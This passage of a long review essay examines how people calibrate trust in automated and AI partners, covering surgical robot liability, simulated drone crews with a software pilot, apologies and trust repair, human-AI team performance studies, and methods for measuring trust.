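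If a supervised robot injures a patient, the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer and the programmer might all be responsible. Jacobs wants the profession to settle this before the first serious case, and thinks patients should know in advance who or what will operate on them and who is accountable. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, warns that automation bias can lead surgeons to passively accept a wrong recommendation. A court could treat that as negligence. But if most surgeons would have accepted the same recommendation, the surgeon looks more like one of Elish's moral crumple zones, and the stronger case may be against whoever relied on a surgeon's approval as the safeguard.

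Regulation may not force anyone to decide who is responsible for a more autonomous robot. The FDA clears many surgical robots if the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Evolving surgical teams* warns of "predicate creep", in which companies add significant features while still claiming equivalence. The da Vinci's motors have always been able to move without a surgeon's hands, and Nordqvist reports that the latest model has more than 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier one. A hospital's existing robot could therefore become more autonomous through a series of software updates, none large enough to make anyone reconsider who is responsible for the robot.

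## What experiments show about trusting a partner-like machine

A software update that makes a surgical robot more autonomous also makes the surgeon's past experience a poorer guide to what the robot will do next. The pasteurisation experiments of the 1990s avoided this problem, because the pumps did one simple job and changed only when the experimenters introduced a fault. Machines that behave more like partners make trust harder to calibrate in four ways:

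- They may be right in ways the operator did not expect, so a surprise is poor evidence of a mistake.
- Updates change how reliable they are, often without changing how they look.
- Their speech and manner can invite trust that their performance has not earned.
- They may adapt to the operator, who then has to judge something that keeps changing in response.

Researchers have studied all four, mostly with students in simple simulations.

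### Correct but surprising actions

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* describes a classification of robot failures by Tolmeijer and colleagues. It distinguishes system failures, in which the robot does something its designers did not intend, from expectation failures, in which it does something its user did not expect. Greg Search's imagined drone, which cuts a corner of its patrol area, would cause only an expectation failure, but an operator watching it turn couldn't immediately tell which kind of failure it was.

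Explanations may help people judge a machine's proposals. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2021 review by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a path planner proposed new routes for a drone. People complied twice as often when they could see the reasons for a proposed change. Their trust in the planner also stopped predicting whether they complied, probably because they could judge each proposal by its reasons. However, more compliance is an improvement only if the planner is usually right, and a bad route can come with a plausible reason.

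### Updates and mixed fleets

In a user study by Bansal and colleagues, improving the AI model lowered the performance of people working with it (cited in Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, 2026).

An invented example shows how this can happen. A driving system handles 80 of 100 situations correctly, and all 20 of its errors occur at roadworks. Its driver has learned to take over there and handles 18 of those 20 situations correctly, so together they get 98 right. An update then fixes the roadworks errors but introduces ten errors scattered over ordinary roads, so the system alone now gets 90 right. The driver's trust was well resolved for the old version, but if the driver still takes over only at roadworks, the two together now get only 88 right.

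Operators also have difficulty distinguishing between machines. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could accept a label or look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. All four drones were always right for some students, while for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time.

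Students who received no information about accuracy rated the bad drone about as trustworthy as the three perfect ones. Other students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response. Their ratings matched the drones' reliability much better, but their performance hardly improved.

In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in the others. Shaw's results may differ because the drones all did the same job, and Shaw suggests testing fleets of different drones. If similarity is the reason, identical combat aircraft running different companies' software would be especially hard to judge. Accurate information about each program would help pilots describe the differences, but Shaw's results suggest that pilots might not act on those differences.

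### Humanlike manner

People may keep trusting a machine for longer when it seems human. In *Almost human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues reported three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an animated character or a person. The advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, particularly when people were less certain about the task.

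De Visser and colleagues called this "trust resilience". It is useful when a reliable machine makes a rare mistake, but harmful when a machine has become unreliable. In their experiment the advice was getting worse, so people whose trust held up were slower to recognise the decline.

A machine's manner can also affect how people judge its character. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* cites research in which humanlike features made a chatbot seem more honest and customers more willing to forgive its failures. A name or a friendly style is a poor reason to think a chatbot honest, since the designer can add either without changing its answers.

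Adding a machine to a team doesn't always raise trust, though. In *When robots reshape teams*, a study of simulated search and rescue, mission commanders trusted the navigator less in teams that included a robot. Yet those teams found about as many victims, 4.2 on average compared with 4.7 for teams without a robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Safety officers in the same teams showed no clear difference in trust.

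### Apologies and trust repair

In the third of de Visser's experiments, the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person might. This largely removed the differences between the computer, the character and the person. De Visser and colleagues later proposed a theory of how trust develops in human–robot teams over longer periods. Henrique and Santos (2025) write in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* that the theory includes apologies, denials and promises to repair damaged trust, and warnings to reduce excessive trust.

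*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) tested apologies and statements of uncertainty in a simulated house search. An artificial team member advised the participant and gave wrong advice halfway through. In the civilian group, trust fell less if the machine had said beforehand that it was uncertain, and recovered more if it apologised. Neither effect appeared in the military group, although both groups trusted the machine more when it communicated uncertainty.

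These experiments show that words can restore trust, but not that the restored trust matches the machine's reliability. Suppose a machine's advice is right 90 per cent of the time, and one error lowers the operator's estimate of its accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent. If the error was a rare lapse, an apology that raises the estimate to 85 per cent brings it closer to the true figure. But if a sensor has failed and the advice is now right only half the time, the same apology leaves the estimate 35 points too high instead of 10.

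A plain apology doesn't let the operator tell these cases apart. "I misread the doorway because of the smoke" would be more useful, if true, because the operator learns when to expect trouble. An accurate statement of uncertainty before the advice is better still, because the operator can check before acting.

People become less forgiving when a machine keeps failing. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and followed each one with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials worked worst. This is reassuring if the robot is unreliable, since people shouldn't fully trust it. To test whether such responses bring trust closer to the robot's actual reliability, experimenters would have to give two groups the same apology, fix the fault for only one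 of them, and see whether the groups' trust diverged.

### Machines that adapt to people

When a machine learns from an operator, its reliability depends partly on what the operator does. The machine can also influence the operator without the operator noticing. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human–AI teams, describes a pursuit game in which implicit guidance from the machine improved people's performance and strengthened their sense of acting autonomously. Such guidance is pleasant to work with, but people who don't know that a machine is steering them can't decide how much to let it guide them.

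Erin Chiou and John Lee argue in *Trusting Automation* (2021) that calibration is too narrow a goal for partner-like machines. Lee's 2004 review with See had helped make it the standard goal. Research on calibration focused mostly on how a machine's reliability affects a person's trust. Chiou and Lee also ask how the person can affect the machine, and how the two resolve conflicts between their goals. They call a machine's capacity to adjust to the person and the situation "responsivity".

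To study responsivity, researchers need to observe a series of exchanges rather than collect a single rating. If a pilot rejects a drone's proposed route because it passes too close to another aircraft, a researcher could record whether the next proposed route stays farther from other aircraft, whether the pilot notices the change, and whether the pilot and drone handle the next conflict faster. Two drones whose proposals are right equally often could differ greatly on these measures.

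But a responsive machine can change its plans too readily. A drone that dropped every route the pilot disliked would be easy to work with, and would also drop good routes that the pilot had misjudged. Researchers would therefore still have to measure how often the machine and the pilot were each right.

### Drone crews with a software pilot

The most thorough experiments on giving a machine a crew member's job used a simulated drone ground station. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a test of 30 crews of three. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled speed and height, and a photographer took pictures of targets. They communicated by typed messages.

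A good photograph required three exchanges in the right order. The navigator told the pilot about the next target and its restrictions. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a height and speed that suited the camera. Afterwards the photographer told the others whether the picture was good, so they could move on.

In ten crews, the pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a theory of human thought that researchers can run as software. It had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it handled some phrasings poorly, so the human members received a template for their messages to it. In ten other crews, the pilot was a student with no experience. In the last ten, a researcher acted as an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

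| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The difference in team score between crews with a software pilot and crews with a novice human pilot could easily be due to chance, so Cooke and colleagues treat them as equal on that measure. The software was clearly worse at the pilot's job, and its crews took longer over each target. In four missions it stopped communicating, and the researchers replaced those crews' scores with statistical estimates, which probably overstate the software's performance.

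In earlier tests, where simple programs filled the other two roles, the same software had scored 889, well above the average human pilot. It scored 608 when people filled those roles. Technical faults must explain some of the drop, but the drop also shows that a test without people may reveal little about how a machine will perform in a crew.

The messages suggest that things went wrong because the software could ask for what it needed but was poor at anticipating what the others needed. Crews with the software volunteered less information and had to repeat themselves more. In crews with a novice pilot, the number of questions about the others' status fell from about 14 in the first mission to 7 in the last, as people learned to send information before anyone asked. In crews with the software, it stayed at about 6. Those crews asked the fewest questions from the start, so the lack of change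 is only weak evidence that they failed to learn.

Cooke, McNeese and their colleagues think one member's habits spread to the rest of the crew, a process they call entrainment. The others began to supply information promptly when the expert pilot asked for it promptly, but became passive when they worked with the passive software. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the journal article that reports the comparison.

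Crews may work differently simply because they believe their pilot is software. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke told some crews that their pilot was a synthetic agent and others that it was a person in another place. The pilot was always a student. The crews who thought the pilot was software gave it more suggestions, but planned ahead less and were less efficient at the targets. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), an early account of this work, reports the impression that people ignored the supposed software and wrote to it tersely.

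In the 1996 blue-team experiment, the team label had no detectable effect, but a different kind of label did affect the drone crews. Whether people think they are dealing with a machine may matter more to them than whether someone calls it a teammate.

### Two ways to train a crew

If habits spread through a crew, a machine might be able to teach good ones. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 30 crews in the same simulator. A researcher pretended to be the software pilot, which let the researchers stage failures at chosen moments.

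All thirty crews had basic training, and ten had only that. In another ten, the pilot also set an example during a practice mission by sending or requesting essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten also learned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they should keep trying if it did not respond.

The crews then flew five missions. From the second mission on, equipment broke down or the automated pilot failed. In one failure, the pilot repeatedly requested information it had already received. In another, a simulated cyberattack sent the aircraft towards an enemy position while the pilot reported that it was on course.

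Crews who had practised with the prompt pilot sent more information for each request, photographed targets more efficiently and overcame more of the pilot's failures than crews with basic training. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not cope better with equipment failures.

After the last mission, crews who had received the warning agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot". Yet they overcame no more of the pilot's failures than crews with basic training. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the warning calibrated people's expectations. It made their trust more durable, but higher trust after a series of failures is evidence of better calibration only if the pilot deserved it. The three groups did not differ clearly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill.

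The practical lesson for trainers is that one mission with a machine that communicated well did more good than a warning about its faults. A person following a script played the machine pilot, so the finding still needs testing with software.

### Do people and machines do better together?

The drone crews are part of a larger pattern. Thomas O'Neill and colleagues' 2022 review covered 76 studies of human–autonomy teams, and all-human teams tended to do better than mixed teams in the studies that compared them. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the studies took place in laboratories. Another review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reports that mixed teams were worse at noticing and responding to unexpected events together, and less able to reorganise when conditions changed.

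The pattern depends on how good the machine is at the task. In a simulation of emergency services, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021, *Who/What Is My Teammate?*) found that all-AI teams scored highest, followed by mixed teams and then all-human teams. Members' perceptions of how well their team shared an understanding of the task did not predict its performance.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, performed better alone.

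People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also recognise bad advice. Results were worse for making decisions than for creating content, where the few studies showed some sign of a gain.

These figures come from an earlier period, when most experiments gave people a prediction from a narrow program and let them accept or reject it. A language model can also discuss the task, draft part of the work and revise it. In an experiment reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. Pairs without AI produced solutions 0.24 standard deviations better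 than those of people working alone without AI. The improvement over that same baseline was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI.

One person with a language model therefore did at least as well as two people without one, and adding a colleague made little difference to average quality. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) paired more than 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. People working with an agent each produced more and wrote better text, but pairs of people produced better images.

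Neither experiment was designed to test Vaccaro's harder question of whether the combination beats the AI alone. The tasks also gave people time to read a draft and reject it. A pilot or driver who has to judge a manoeuvre in progress is in a situation closer to that of participants in the older experiments. As machines improve, there will be more tasks like those where adding a person lowered performance.

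### Combining judgements and delegating them

Much of the loss comes from how people and machines combine their judgements, which Nalisnick and colleagues analysed mathematically. They use "calibration" to describe predictions, not trust. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated across a broad group of cases but not within narrower ones, so one must specify the group.

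In one arrangement, a formula combines the machine's probabilities with the person's answer. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the combined prediction stays calibrated for the groups the machine distinguishes but not for those the person distinguishes. This happens because the person usually gives a single answer without saying how sure they are.

Suppose a flight computer's sensors give the same reading on 300 flights, and 160 of those flights have severe ice on the wing. The computer estimates a 53 per cent chance of severe ice each time. The pilot looks out of the window, forms a well-calibrated estimate, and tells the computer only "ice" or "no ice".

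| What the pilot sees | Flights | Flights with severe ice | Pilot's estimate | Pilot's answer | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 100 | 90 | 90% | Ice | 75% |
| Faint signs | 100 | 60 | 60% | Ice | 75% |
| No signs | 100 | 10 | 10% | No ice | 10% |

The pilot reports "ice" to the computer on 200 flights, of which 150 have severe ice, so the best combined estimate is 75 per cent. This is correct for the 200 flights as a whole, and far more useful than 53 per cent. But the pilot knows whether the signs are strong or faint, and the combined estimate leaves this out, so it is 15 points too low when they are strong and 15 points too high when they are faint.

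Letting pilots report how confident they are would help if they could do so accurately, but people often can't. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest instead collecting several human answers, or training the machine to be calibrated for the groups that the person distinguishes.

The researchers also warn against counting the same evidence twice. A partner is most useful when it has different information. A common formula for combining a person's judgment with a machine's treats the two as independent, although both may be based on the same picture. When the researchers combined an image classifier with labels that 145 people had given to photographs, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combined result. In another test, on skin lesions, a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the classifier saw only the image. Better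 calibration of the classifier did improve the combined result in that test.

The other arrangement is to delegate each decision to either the person or the machine. The person and the machine each keep their own calibration, but a rule or program has to assign the decisions, which requires information about where each of them is better.

Suppose the window is clean on half of all flights and frosted on the other half. The pilot judges ice correctly 95 per cent of the time through a clean window and 55 per cent through a frosted one, while the computer is right 80 per cent of the time either way. The best policy is to use the pilot when the window is clean and the computer when it is frosted, which is right 87.5 per cent of the time. But a selector with no information about the window has only the pilot's average of 75 per cent to go on, so it will choose the computer on every flight and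 be right 80 per cent of the time.

A sensor on the window would solve this particular problem, but the more finely the pilot's skill varies, the more the selector needs to know what the pilot knows. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a selector with enough of that knowledge might make the person unnecessary. If the person relies on information that no sensor can supply, some loss is unavoidable. Drivers who act as the selector face the same problem, as in the invented fog example.

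### A program that recommends whom to trust

Henrique and Santos propose giving the selector's job to a program that uses a contextual bandit, a method for learning from results which choice works best in each situation. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to try them to learn which pays best.

For a medical diagnosis, the program takes in the features of the case, the doctor's opinion, the AI's opinion and their joint decision. It estimates which answer will earn the most reward, then marks each opinion as one to trust or distrust in this case. When the true diagnosis is known, the program receives a reward or a penalty and updates its estimates.

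Henrique and Santos also define a measure of how badly trust was calibrated over a series of decisions:

T = G − g

G is the reward the team would have earned by always choosing the best answer, and g is what it actually earned. A T of zero means the team lost no reward.

Researchers tested the method on records from three earlier experiments, about speed dating, the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release, and bowel growths. In the bowel experiment, 21 specialists made 8,619 diagnoses from videos of 504 growths, gaining a point when right and losing one when wrong. Their points work out to an accuracy of 80 per cent alone and 85 per cent after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, and the best version of the new method reached 96 per cent. Across the three sets of records, rewards rose by 10 to 38 per cent.

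Hospitals may not see such gains. Henrique and Santos tried three learning methods, and a different one won on each set of records. The best method for the bowel diagnoses did worse than the original teams on the defendants. Each growth also came up about 17 times, with different specialists, so the program may have learned to recognise some of them. The program needs prompt and accurate feedback, which is rare in medicine, and nobody has yet used it to advise people during their work.

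The measure T is also flawed because it counts every lost point as a failure of trust, although a team can lose points because neither member knew the answer. When the program can supply its own answer, as it did for the defendants, it becomes a third adviser, so some of the improvement may come from better predictions instead of better trust. The people in the team would also have to decide how far to trust the program.

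### The case against calibrating trust

Other researchers think this line of work has the wrong goal. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. A tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was trustworthy, but the hiker needed help with a different question, such as whether to wait, turn back or look for shelter.

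Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which they are not. People can calibrate their trust in a machine only if they have a correct answer to compare with the machine's, a stable standard for judging it, and a fixed set of options. Large-world problems may lack all three. A machine that helps people with such a problem can change what they want, and therefore the standard by which its advice is judged.

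They therefore want people and machines to work together on three levels: which option to choose, how to choose, and what the goals and options are. They use the term "bidirectional alignment" to mean that both sides adjust to each other. They argue that asking only whether to accept a recommendation leaves out the higher levels.

One could reply that the hiker's trust was poorly calibrated after all. Lee and See wanted people to distinguish between a machine's abilities. A hiker who trusted the tool to find the shortest path, but not the safest, would have had good reason to look further. On this view, calibrated trust is still the right goal, but the trust needs to be more specific.

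Pilots, drivers and surgeons also hand over many tasks that are close to small-world problems, such as holding a lane or placing a stitch. They can calibrate their trust in a machine for these tasks, even if choosing where to land in a storm is a large-world problem. A machine that helps set goals would need more trust than one that measures distances, so involving machines at that higher level makes trust harder to calibrate.

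Benk and Sokol accept part of this. They say that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and that trust is not irrelevant, a more modest position than their title suggests. They also concede that people will find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success because the process was sound. Their argument is a good reason to check what question a machine is answering before measuring how much people trust the answer, but they do not yet offer an experiment showing that people decide better when they work on all three levels.

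### How good the measures are

All these experiments depend on measuring trust, and the three common methods have different weaknesses.

Questionnaires let researchers ask people directly about trust, but the wording affects the results. In the training experiment, responses to one blunt statement about trusting the pilot showed an effect, while responses to a longer questionnaire did not. Crews also answered both only after the first and last missions, so their answers can't show what happened to trust when the pilot failed.

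Reliance is easier to observe than trust, and Henrique and Santos use it instead. But the two can differ, as they did in the path-planning experiment once people could see the planner's reasons.

Researchers can record physiological measures, such as heart rate and brain activity, continuously without interrupting the work. These measures are hard to interpret because a pilot's heart may beat faster due to distrust, effort or an enemy aircraft ahead. Johnson and colleagues recorded facial expressions and heart activity, but tested their predictions about trust with questionnaires.

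These methods measure calibration only if the researcher also knows how reliable the machine was in each situation. Shaw's experiment is a useful model because the drones differed by a known amount and students rated each one separately. A more direct test would be to ask people, before they see each result, how likely the machine is to be right, and compare their answers with how often it is right in easy and difficult cases. This is practical in a simulator that can pause, but much less so in a car or cockpit, where answering would distract people from the machine.
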